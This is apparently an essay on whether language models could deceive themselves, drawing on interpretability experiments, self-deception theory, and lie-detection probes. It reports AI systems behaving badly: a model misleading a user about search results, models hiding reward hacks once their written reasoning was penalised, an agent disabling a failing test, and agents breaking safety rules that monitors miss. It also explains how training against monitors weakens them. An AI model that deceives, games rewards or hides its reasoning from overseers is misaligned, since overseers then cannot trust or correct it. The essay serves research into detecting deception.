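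With no instruction, the concept almost never appeared in the J-space. An instruction to ignore it made it appear more often, which Gurnee and colleagues compare to the "white bear" effect, in which people told not to think of a white bear think of one more often. Comparing against no instruction makes this effect look stranger than it is, because merely mentioning a concept put it in the J-space on most trials, almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. Compared with a mention, forbidding the thought made little difference, and calling the concept irrelevant reduced its presence in every model tested.

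Models have some ability to keep a named concept out of the J-space, but it is imperfect and depends on how the request is worded. Any motive for keeping the concept out is in the prompt, which is available to the model. Nothing false replaces the concept.

A related experiment does put something false in the J-space. The researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was Python. In other versions, it had to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, that a noun was a verb, or that a lowercase word was in capitals. They compared the resulting activations with those for text that really had the imagined property. They conclude that such instructions can change what is in the J-space but not how the rest of the network represents the text.

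This is better described as pretending than as self-deception, because the instruction to imagine remains in the prompt and the model could presumably say that the code is really JavaScript. It does have much of the structure that Pinker describes, with an accurate and an inaccurate representation of the same matter, and the inaccurate one closer to speech.

The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied a sentence about a painting. The bridge appeared in the lens anyway, and so did "damn". They repeated this with 40 concepts and compared the finished model with its base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no post-training.

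| Words in the lens's top five when the prompt forbade the thought | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Words beginning with "fail" | 17% of trials | 93% of trials |
| "damn" | 30% of trials | 82% of trials |

Neither kind of word ever appeared when the prompt told the model to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret the words as a sign that the model appraises its own thinking, but acknowledge that they might be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure. Their data could hardly separate the two explanations, because the forbidden concept reached the lens's top five in nearly every trial, which left almost no successful suppressions for comparison. If the model does register its failures, it does so in the J-space, where they are available for report, whereas a mechanism for self-deception would keep them from being reported.

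### Keeping a word out of the answer

A model can also keep a concept out of its text while the concept stays in the J-space. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache proposed that Anthropic try tests that psychologists use on people. Their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, which Anthropic invited, describes the company's version of a test that pits deliberate control against an automatic response.

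The model read a passage that implied a concept without naming it. For example, a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implies France. The researchers then asked it to name either the concept or something else from the same category. They removed the concept's J-lens direction from either the early or the late layers of the band where the J-space is active.

Removing "France" from the late layers made the model less likely to say it under either instruction, as expected of layers that prepare the next word. Removing it from the early layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it say the name about five times as often when told not to. The model apparently needs "France" in the J-space to avoid saying it.

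Sackeim and Gur raised a puzzle about self-deceivers, who must somehow recognise a threatening truth in order to block it. In the model, the signal that guides the blocking is the concept itself, which is among the contents the model can report. This doesn't fit Trivers's theory, in which the self-deceiver keeps the truth in the unconscious so that the speaking part doesn't have it. The model is more like someone playing a party game with a forbidden word, who has to keep the word in mind to avoid saying it. A model that concealed a fact in this way would therefore be hiding it only from its audience.

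In a more troubling example, from an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, the model chose to search for recent interpretability research, and the auditor returned fabricated results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented progress in the field, misleading the user about what the search had returned. But its suspicion was already present in the J-space while it was reading the results, when the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud".

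Disagreement can go unspoken in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then started its reply with a commitment to the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens immediately afterwards, yet the model still argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases and ended its turn in 11%. When the researchers started the reply with a factual error or with a preference that made no sense for the person described, the model argued for it only 3% of the time. "BUT" was also much weaker in those cases, so it was not just a general response to mistakes. Again, the part of the network that feeds reports contained an objection that the text left out.

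The earlier example of a model that misdescribes how it adds two numbers is the opposite case, because the network carries out a process that the model fails to report even when asked. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to human confabulation, in which people sincerely give fictitious explanations of their own behaviour. In choice blindness experiments, for instance, people fail to notice that the outcome of a decision is not the one they chose. Dehaene and Naccache say that the parallel in models is not yet well documented.

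Confabulation produces false reports without any need to hide the truth. Training may have rewarded the model for giving a plausible explanation of addition, but it would have earned the same reward with or without an accurate record of its method. Calling the false account self-deception would require evidence that the model could have reported the real method and that training had discouraged it from doing so.

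### Who would be deceived

Trivers's theory requires an audience and a deceived part within the speaker. A chatbot's users and graders can serve as the audience, but the deceived part is harder to identify. The obvious candidate is the assistant, the character the model learns to speak as in post-training. The J-space does not qualify because it is a set of activations, which cannot be deceived.

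Gurnee and colleagues looked for the assistant's point of view by applying the lens to a finished model and its base model. In one prompt, a user says they have taken some Tylenol and their pain has gone. When the dose was 8,000 mg, a dangerous amount, the finished model's readout in the middle of the user's sentence included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When the dose was a normal 1,000 mg, it included "safe". The base model's readout at the same word was "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

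Nine prompts in which the user mentioned a bereavement gave a similar result. Words such as "sorry" and "grief" appeared in both models' lenses during the reply, but in the finished model they were also prominent while it was processing the user's message. These words could be early preparation for a sympathetic answer. That explanation fits less well when the finished model plays a character other than Claude. In those conversations, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared in the lens at the start of the model's turn, although "disclaimer" was nowhere in the text. The base model's lens never ranked either word highly on the same transcripts.

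The base model already has a J-space that supports reasoning, so the divide exists before post-training gives the model a consistent point of view, when there is no obvious self to deceive. After post-training, the assistant's assessments appear inside the J-space. Self-deception would require another part of the network to hold a more accurate assessment and withhold it from the assistant, and none of these experiments found such a part. In the clearest case of a false report alongside accurate processing, the model wrote Spanish and called it French because researchers had edited its activations.

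It isn't clear how many selves a model would have. In their part of the invited commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, writing for the AI welfare nonprofit Eleos AI Research, consider two possibilities if models are conscious at all. Each pass through the network might be conscious separately, or one stream of experience might run through a whole conversation. On the first view, one self would hold a truth at one token and a different self would deny it at the next, which would be more like one person lying to another than one person deceiving themselves.

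### A set, a stream or a workspace

The image of a conscious mind with a guarded boundary assumes that the reportable contents belong together. Butlin and colleagues separate three claims about them, each stronger than the one before:

- **Privileged set:** some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- **Privileged stream:** these representations form a unified whole, for example because the same mechanisms admit them and pass them on.
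- **Global workspace:** the stream also has the structure that global workspace theory describes. Specialised modules work in parallel and compete for a limited space, whose contents then go out to all of them.

They consider the evidence for a privileged set of representations strong, but such a set might not form a single stream. They imagine a model in which some representations are accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with little contact between the two. The lens might find both kinds merely because both promote future words. Such a model would have no single recipient from which to hide anything.

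Some evidence points to a stream. As the model worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens in that order, so earlier contents seem to shape later ones. Some attention heads also specialise in passing on J-space content. Butlin and colleagues find the evidence from these heads inconclusive, because the scores are averages and each head might serve only a fragment of the J-space. The list experiments, in which one category displaces another, are arguably better evidence of a shared space, since filling one of several unrelated stores would not require emptying another.

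Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop global workspace theory, go further and call the J-space an analogue of the human workspace. Like the contents of the workspace, its contents are reportable, limited in number, widely connected and usable for many tasks, while routine processing goes on without them. The pair also list differences, some of which later experiments narrowed:

| Feature | Human workspace | J-space |
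|---|---|---|
| Entry | All or nothing: a stimulus near the threshold either spreads widely or dies away | Given a blend of two country names, early layers track the blend, but later ones settle on one country |
| Capacity | Three or four items | About 25 active directions, but only about six unrelated words |
| Physical basis | Probably specialised neurons with long connections | The same units that carry everything else |
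| Sustained activity | Feedback loops | None within a single pass, though layers work in sequence and the model rereads its own output |
| Basis for a lasting self | A body and long-term memory of events | Neither |

Even if this divide perfectly matched the one between conscious and unconscious processing in workspace theory, that would not mean one side was guarding itself from the other. In workspace theory, information stays unconscious because it is too weak, loses the competition for space or belongs to a routine process. None of these requires a motive. Dehaene and Naccache raise a possibility closer to self-deception, but only as a suggestion for an experiment. A model would be partitioned so that it has two J-spaces that sometimes disagree, like the hemispheres of a split-brain patient.

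### Could the workspace claim have failed?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks the comparison with consciousness is empty. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, he argues that a theory of consciousness is testable only if its predictions can conflict with independent evidence, usually subjects' reports. If a theory equates consciousness with reportability, its predictions and the evidence come from the same source and can never conflict. Hoel thinks the J-lens has this problem because it works backwards from a model's words.

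He adds that the researchers excluded the last layers, where the lens shows only the next word, for reasons they call "somewhat post-hoc". He also cites an outside analysis of open models that did not find the sharp division into early, middle and late layers seen in Sonnet 4.5, though he avoids relying on it. Nanda's team found a similar but less clean division in Qwen.

The best reply to Hoel's criticism is to separate consciousness from function. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences, and their claims about function could have turned out to be false. A network might have used one set of representations to answer questions and another to reason. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" might have changed the language the model wrote in. The way the lens is built doesn't rule out either result. Hoel's criticism does count against treating reportability as a discovery,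 and against calling the J-space a conscious mind on this evidence. Butlin and colleagues are also highly uncertain about experience in models, even though they see evidence of access consciousness, which means that information is available for report, reasoning and control.

### Directions that span the whole stream

There is a mathematical objection to the boundary itself. With enough J-lens directions, and with negative weights allowed, a weighted sum of those directions can typically reproduce any activation in the residual stream. On this view, no activation is strictly outside what the directions can represent, so there is no separate compartment where a truth could be hidden.

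The reply depends on the limit on how many directions a sum may use. Let $\mathcal{F}_k$ be the set of activations that at most $k$ directions can build without negative weights. The distance of an activation $x$ from the J-space is then

$$d_k(x) = \min_{y \in \mathcal{F}_k} \|x - y\|$$

For small $k$, most activations are far from the J-space. The split also affects what the model reports, since the part of a concept built from 16 directions drove those reports far better than the much larger remainder did. But the boundary is a matter of degree, because $d_k(x)$ can only shrink or stay the same as $k$ grows, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of $k$ is somewhat arbitrary.

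The divide also depends on the model's vocabulary. "Tchaikovsky" is several tokens long, so it has no J-lens direction of its own. The researchers built directions for such words by averaging the activations just before the model would say each word and contrasting that average with the averages for other words. When they asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and swapped the "Tchaikovsky" direction for the "Beethoven" one, the model's answer changed from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens directions of the names' first tokens could not produce this change. A concept can therefore be missing from the J-space because its name takes more than one token, even though the model can reason with the concept and say its name.

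## Whether training would preserve the truth behind a false statement

Suppose training rewards a model for saying something false, for example that a product has no known faults. The network could earn the reward by continuing to represent the faults accurately and changing only what it says about them, or by coming to represent the product as faultless. A probe could find the truth only in the first case. Pinker argues that, for human minds, keeping an accurate representation is usually the better design.

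### The thermometer and the potted plants

Pinker imagines someone who dresses too warmly because they put on a sweater whenever the thermometer shows 65°F or less, when a cut-off of 60°F would be better. They could either set the thermometer five degrees high, so that it shows 70°F when the temperature is really 65°F, or leave the thermometer alone and lower the cut-off. Both changes lead to the same decisions about the sweater. If $T$ is the true temperature, the altered thermometer shows $T + 5$, and under the old rule the person puts on a sweater when $T + 5 \le 65$, which is the same as $T \le 60$.

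But the same person also uses the thermometer to decide when to bring in the potted plants. On a night when the temperature is 30°, the altered thermometer shows 35°, so the plants stay outside and die. Changing the rule for sweaters instead would not have harmed them. Pinker concludes that when more than one decision rule uses a piece of information, we should always adjust the rule rather than the information. A false reading can do more damage with each additional use of the information, while changing one rule takes the same effort.

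He makes the same point about overconfidence. Suppose a venture has a 35% chance of success and is worth trying, but a person acts only when the chance seems to exceed 50%. A delusion that the chance is 70% would get the person to act. Lowering the threshold to 30% would also work, without creating a false estimate that could mislead other decisions.

Pinker allows an exception for information that only one rule uses. The reading and the rule can then merge into a single reflex that leads straight from cold air to putting on a sweater, so no separate representation of the temperature is needed. A network that worked this way would contain no temperature representation, accurate or false, for a probe to find.

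### What gradient descent would change

Pinker describes the best design, but training may not find it. Gradient descent, which is used to train nearly all neural networks, calculates how a small change to each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) would affect the error in the network's output. It then changes all the weights at once, each in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure does not inherently favour changing a rule over changing a representation.

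A thermometer that learned by gradient descent would show the difference. Let $b$ be the number of degrees by which it reads too high, starting at 0, and let $\theta$ be the sweater cut-off, starting at 65. The person puts on a sweater when $T + b \le \theta$, so only the difference $\theta - b$ affects behaviour, and it needs to fall to 60. Raising $b$ by one degree has the same effect as lowering $\theta$ by one degree, so with equal learning rates, gradient descent changes both equally and stops at $b = 2.5$ and $\theta = 62.5$, with half of the correction made in the thermometer.

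Now add $n$ other rules that already work, each with its own adjustable cut-off, and train them all together on squared errors. Any change to the thermometer now causes errors elsewhere until the other cut-offs move to compensate. In a problem this simple, gradient descent ends at the nearest set of values that makes every rule correct, which gives

$$b = \frac{5}{n+2}$$

With one other rule, the thermometer ends up 1.7 degrees too high, and with eight, half a degree. Pinker's conclusion therefore holds as a tendency. The more uses a fact has, the less of the correction goes into falsifying it, though some always does.

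The other rules protect the thermometer only if training exercises them. If all the practice takes place in summer, the plant rule never makes a mistake, and gradient descent adjusts the thermometer as if only the sweater rule used it. Post-training focused on one narrow kind of question could have the same effect. A model might need the truth about a product's faults to answer an engineer, but if that training includes no engineers' questions, it does nothing to preserve the truth.

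The split also depends on the learning rates. If the thermometer learned faster than the cut-off, it would take more than half of the correction. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) provides a loose parallel from real networks. It studies grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples later learns the general rule behind them. The training procedure affected how many neurons carried out the solution. Rebalancing the learning signal for each neuron separately spread the solution across more neurons, while using one shared adjustment for each group of eight or more left it as concentrated as usual. The experiments show that the task alone does not determine where in a network a solution ends up, though they do not test whether a representation stays true.

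Evidence from language models is mixed. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) fine-tuned a publicly available model to raise its score on a measure of how well a tutor adapts to each learner. The score rose from 0.05 to 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1, but educators rating the results blind gave the fine-tuned versions 3.03 and the originals 4.46. The model had learned to repeat whichever teaching decision scored best. The researchers traced the change to the model's output matrix, where it had memorised its training answers. This is close to Pinker's preferred remedy of applying a new rule to an old representation, although the task was unusually easy to satisfy that way.

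*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), by contrast, found that training on a narrow subject left a mark on the activations themselves. The researchers gave an AI agent the differences in activations between base models and chat models that had been further trained on synthetic documents. The agent could detect the narrow training even though those differences also included the much larger change from base model to chat model. But the training may only have added this mark, by pushing all of a model's activations towards its subject, and left intact what the model already represented about that subject.

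Pinker's argument should apply most strongly to content in the J-space. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that J-lens directions connect more broadly than other directions with the weights that write to and read from the residual stream. A false entry there could therefore affect many answers, as swapping "France" for "China" did. A fact outside the J-space may have only one use, as the thermometer does in Pinker's exception.

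### What the audience can see

In Trivers's theory, people hide the truth from themselves because it would otherwise show in their face and voice. Written text has no such cues. A grader who reads only a model's answers sees the same words whether or not the network represents them as false, so losing the truth would earn the model no extra reward. This removes the main benefit of self-deception, but the two that von Hippel and Trivers added might survive in a weaker form. A model that represents both a truth and a falsehood could contradict itself in a long conversation, and dropping the truth would remove that risk. A grader might also penalise what looks like an honest mistake less than what looks like a lie.

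A model's developers, unlike a human liar's audience, can also read its activations. Keeping a truth out of the model's output does not hide it from them, because a probe does not depend on what the model writes. Hiding it would require removing the truth from the model's representations or altering it there. The arrangement that Trivers describes, with the truth intact but out of reach of speech, suits an audience that can only observe speech and facial expressions, and would fail against developers who can probe the model.

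Reading a model's activations and writing up the results does not by itself change the model's weights, though. Among humans, catching a liar can damage the liar's prospects, and over many generations this affects which genes spread.

Evolution also acts on genes, whereas gradient descent acts directly on the weights that store a network's facts. Evolution can favour genes that build brains prone to certain errors, but it cannot set a particular belief, which is why Trivers needed a general mechanism for self-deception. Gradient descent could replace a single stored fact with a false one without creating any such mechanism, so a network could arrive at a convenient false belief more directly than an animal could.

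### Hostile telepaths

Michael "Valentine" Smith, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, discussed readers who can act on what they find in a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong. He defines a hostile telepath as someone who seems able to read your internal states and whom you do not trust to leave you no worse off because of what they find. In his example, a child's angry mother demands that he be sorry and checks whether he is. An insincere apology will not fool her. One way out is for the child to stop being aware of what he really feels, so that he cannot give it away.

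Smith presents this as one cause of at least one kind of self-deception. He suspects that hostile telepaths account for well over half of all self-deception, but he thinks the reasoning would stand even if they accounted for only 10%. He also stresses that there are other solutions, such as discovering that the telepath is not hostile. Two reviewers objected that the mother in his example may mean well. He replied that her intentions don't matter, because the child has to deal with the threat as he perceives it.

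For gradient descent, by contrast, perception matters only through its effect on the model's behaviour. The reading matters only if it changes the training, whether through the reward, the choice of training examples, or the developers' choice of which version of a model to keep. If the false statement also continues to earn a reward, the network can satisfy both pressures either by no longer representing the truth or by representing it in a form that the reader misses. Honesty would satisfy the reader too, but the network would lose the reward for the falsehood. Training a model against a detector can therefore weaken the detector.

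How far this would go depends on how much harm losing the truth would do, which is the problem Pinker raised. Losing a fact that many tasks require, such as the temperature at which water freezes, would make the model worse at those tasks. A fact about why the model took a particular action a moment ago may have hardly any other use, so training is more likely to remove it. Unfortunately, these are the facts that developers worried about deception most want to read.

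Google tries to keep its monitoring from having this effect. According to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company avoids "training directly against our monitors" and does not use their output as a training signal. It does use what the monitors find to make its systems harder to exploit. Mowshowitz suspects that indirect pressure may be one reason models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor across the industry. If he is right, monitoring can act like a mildly hostile telepath even when no one has decided to punish the model for its thoughts.

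Training might favour a distorted view of the facts even if nobody read the model's reasoning at all. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers an AI agent that earns a reward for completing a mission and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Breaking the rule pays when

$$g > p f$$

where $g$ is the extra reward for breaking it, $p$ is the chance of detection and $f$ is the penalty. In that case, Baum argues, training can lead the agent to treat safety rules as obstacles, and no longer as evidence of what its developers want. He finds that a similar analysis can explain motivated reasoning even when the reward does not evaluate the reasoning directly. Presumably, reasoning that concludes "this is allowed" leads more often to the profitable action, and training reinforces the steps that came before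 a reward. The result would resemble the biased-processing account of self-deception, in which an accurate judgment may never form.

Smith and Baum both describe incentives, but we can't infer from an incentive how strongly a real training run responds to it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) notes that discussion of how models' traits change during reinforcement learning (training through rewards) relies mostly on qualitative arguments. It introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could show whether penalizing detected lies mostly produces honest models or models that no longer represent the truth.

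### A penalty on written reasoning

An accident at Google came close to the situation that Smith describes. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacks (solutions that earn the reward without doing the task as its designers intended) was also applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning.

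The detailed figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. It was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. Over the course of training:

- words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning;
- features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common;
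- the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% measures vocabulary, so it does not mean that the model admitted to 61% fewer hacks. If the features in the second item are a fair guide to the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen by only about a tenth, from about 89 to 80, while the number it left unmentioned would have quadrupled, from about 11 to 46.

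Google also did a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that the mentions stopped in the penalized run because of the penalty, and not because the model became terser with training.

The result fits Pinker's preference for changing the rule. Training still rewarded shortcuts but penalized talking about them, and the model changed what it said more than what it did. But written reasoning is a kind of speech, so the penalty applied to speech and not to the activations. The figures don't show whether the network still represented its unmentioned hacks as hacks. Researchers could check by applying the J-lens during such a hack and looking for words such as "cheat" or "hack".

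A penalty can have this effect without targeting talk of hacking. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training runs in which publicly available models learned to hack their tasks. Some runs included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from straying too far from the way it wrote before the training. The models in those runs still learned to hack, but their reasoning described actually solving the problem. One possible explanation is that the original model would have written about solving it, so the penalty lowered the reward for honest talk of hacking.

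Google's accident isn't the only one. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* concerns similar mistakes at Anthropic ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning). It warns that misleading reasoning might lead observers to wrongly conclude that a model's bad behavior was unintentional. Von Hippel and Trivers expected human self-deceivers to benefit from the same kind of error. The post adds that future models could inherit the problem if developers start their training with reasoning from the affected models.

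### Training what a model would say if asked

In Google's run, training changed a model's words without improving its behavior. Counterfactual reflection training had the opposite result. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model's unspoken reasoning uses the same representations as its answers, then changing the answers it would give about a situation should also change its reasoning in that situation, even when nobody asks about it.

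They took 10,000 tasks from the environments that Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning, had Claude Haiku 4.5 begin each one, and interrupted it at a random point with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They gave the same model twenty principles from the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and asked it to answer by applying the relevant ones to the case in its own words. In one case, the model had just disabled part of a program to silence a failing test, and in its answer it identified this as deceptive. The researchers then removed the principles from the text and trained the model to produce the same answers without them. They calculated the training error only on the answers, so the training never rewarded or penalised the model's conduct in the tasks.

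The researchers then tested the model without asking it to reflect. One test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had looked for a software bug, failed to find one, and created one by editing the code. The model had to continue each transcript with a short progress report. The other test used 100 role-plays in which the model's instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to bring in larger fees. Another language model graded the responses from 0 (fully honest) to 1 (fully deceptive). After training, the J-lens directions for some words about ethics and reflection had become more active, and the researchers also removed these directions from the activations.

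| Test and model | Score | Score with the directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented bug, before training | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Invented bug, after training | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden aim, before training | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Hidden aim, after training | 0.05 | 0.23 |

After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were more active in the model's J-space before it wrote anything. In the invented-bug test, removing these words from the J-space almost eliminated the improvement. In the hidden-aim test, the trained model remained much more honest than the original even without them, so most of its advantage there must have come through something else. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this could be other J-space content that their word list missed, or changes that the lens does not capture.

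The two results are compatible because the model had to do different things in each kind of training. In Google's run, it could avoid the penalty by staying silent, which requires changing only its rule for when to speak. In reflection training, it had to say what was dishonest about a particular situation, so it had to draw on a representation of that situation, which could then also influence its conduct. Hacking also still earned reward in Google's run, whereas reflection training offered no competing reward for dishonesty. Since the models and the training methods differed as well, the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. Adding reflection training to a run that still rewarded hacking would be a more direct test.

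Reflection training did not introduce a falsehood, and the model probably represented the bug as invented throughout. Its reports mostly changed from wording that a careful reader could see through to outright admission. But training on what a model says may also carry falsehoods into its silent reasoning. Training a model to stay quiet about a product's faults might leave its representation of them intact. Training it to explain at length, in many different contexts, why the product has no faults would require much more supporting content, and could build the falsehood into representations that the rest of the network uses. Experiments that deliberately train false beliefs into models test how deeply such training can change them.

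## Reading an unspoken truth with probes

If training changes only a model's outputs, its activations should still encode the truth, and a probe is the simplest tool for finding it. A probe's performance depends heavily on its training examples. The most useful examples are outputs that contradict what the model represents internally as true, and these are also the hardest to obtain.

### Building a truth probe

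The basic recipe has five steps:

1. Collect statements and label each one true or false.
2. Run them through the model and record the activation at one layer, often at the last token of each statement.
3. Average the activations for the true statements, do the same for the false ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction in the space of activations.
4. Score new activations by how far they point along that direction, and choose a threshold that separates "true" from "false".
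5. Test the probe on kinds of statements that it was not trained on.

If $\mu_T$ and $\mu_F$ are the two averages, the direction $w$ and the score $s$ of an activation $h$ are

$$w = \mu_T - \mu_F, \qquad s(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

where $b$ is a constant that puts the threshold at zero. Many researchers use logistic regression instead, which chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i s(h_i)}\right)$$

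Here $y_i$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. An example on the wrong side of the threshold adds a lot to this sum, while one far on the correct side adds almost nothing.

The threshold matters as much as the direction, because a lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest answers. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported that a linear probe caught 96% of lies in a set of role-playing scenarios, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt the probe at the UK AI Security Institute and reported in *Did you lie?* (2026) that the released code had set the threshold using scores for individual tokens, although the probe classified each answer by the average score of its tokens. With the threshold corrected, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

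AUROC measures how well a detector separates lies from honest answers without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing gives 50%. A high AUROC means a usable threshold may exist, but whoever deploys the probe still has to find it.

### A method without labels

Labels come from people, so a probe might learn what people would call true instead of what the model represents as true. Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels altogether in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes-or-no question and makes two versions of it, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "no". The researchers subtract the average activation of each group, so that the probe cannot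 simply detect which answer is present. They then train a probe that turns each activation into a probability $p$, using the loss

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, since exactly one of the answers should be true. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.01.

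But a probe can minimize this loss without tracking truth. For example, its loss would be zero if it gave "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 whenever a question mentions an animal, and did the reverse for all other questions. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that the same holds for any property that some questions have and others lack. They also added irrelevant words to questions at random, and found that the method could pick out those words instead of the answers. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes trained on simple statements did badly on the same statements with a "not" added. Logical consistency was not enough to identify truth, and most later work on lie detection went back to using labels.

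### Why the training examples must include lies

Labels do not solve the problem if the model sincerely agrees with all of them. Suppose that an activation has just two numbers. The first tracks whether the model represents a statement as true (2) or false (−2), and the second tracks whether it asserts the statement (3) or denies it (−3). There are four possible cases:

| What the model does | Activation |
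|---|---|
| Asserts a statement it represents as true | (2, 3) |
| Denies a statement it represents as false | (−2, −3) |
| Asserts a statement it represents as false | (−2, 3) |
| Denies a statement it represents as true | (2, −3) |

If the training set contains all four cases equally often, the average is (2, 0) for true statements and (−2, 0) for false ones. The probe's direction is their difference, (4, 0). It gives the knowing falsehood at (−2, 3) a score of

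$$4 \times (-2) + 0 \times 3 = -8$$

The score is negative, so the probe classifies the statement as false while the model asserts it, and the lie is caught.

Now suppose that the training set contains only sincere cases. The averages are (2, 3) and (−2, −3), the direction is (4, 6), and the same lie scores

$$4 \times (-2) + 6 \times 3 = +10$$

The probe now classifies the statement as true because it relies more on assertion than on truth. It would have made no mistakes on its training data, where truth and assertion always coincided.

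Honest and dishonest examples need not be exactly balanced. If a fraction $f$ of the examples in each class are dishonest, the direction becomes $(4,\ 6(1-2f))$, and the lie scores $-8 + 18(1-2f)$, which is negative once $f$ exceeds 5/18, or about 28%. Logistic regression could work with fewer dishonest examples in this noiseless case, because it tends towards the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin, which is the first coordinate. Either way, a truth probe needs some examples in which the model's output differs from what it represents internally.

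### How do researchers know that a model is lying?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that nobody yet has enough examples with reliable labels. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false to achieve something. Labelling a case as strategic requires knowing what the model believes and wants, and they identify three ways to get this wrong.

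The model may be acting by reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. Smith and colleagues suspect that a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is more like the dog. To tell, researchers would have to change the circumstances, for instance by making the listener sceptical, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

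The model may also be playing a part for an audience that knows its lines are false, in which case it isn't deceiving anyone. MASK, a test of honesty, includes a scene in which a secret agent must tell the President whether someone has breached a secure facility. When Smith and colleagues gave this scene to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model lied, but it also wrote stage directions about its posture and steady voice. When asked who would probably write prompts like those in MASK, it often suggested an AI safety researcher.

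Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very difficult to convince it otherwise. They think the prompt had changed its belief about its own identity, in which case its answers were sincere. Mistaking such answers for lies matters most for the analogy with self-deception, because a model that has accepted a falsehood has no contrary belief to conceal. A probe that detects no lie would be right, but a researcher who had labelled the answer a lie would wrongly count the result as the probe's failure.

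The model may not have had a fact to conceal. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a game in which a model secretly chooses a number from 1 to 10 and replies only "DONE". If the model always outputs its highest-scoring token up to that point, its internal state is identical in every game. But if its later answer involves some randomness, it may name different numbers in different games. No particular number was fixed in advance for a probe to find.

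The labels also contain more ordinary errors. One dataset labels a model as lying if it answers a question about hazardous knowledge correctly in harmless wordings but wrongly when the wording suggests a harmful purpose. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer marked as correct in each example, and it disagreed in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest.

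Smith and colleagues discuss several ways around these problems, including looking for known falsehoods regardless of intent, taking labels from the model's written reasoning, and training beliefs into a model. They consider all of these methods useful but none sufficient. Two studies published in 2026 combine these methods.

### Models with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to behave in a hidden way and deny it, then checked that the models contained knowledge of what they were denying. To train them, they wrote instructions for each behaviour and had a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model follow them. Another model tidied the responses, and the researchers then trained the Qwen model to give the tidied responses without the instructions.

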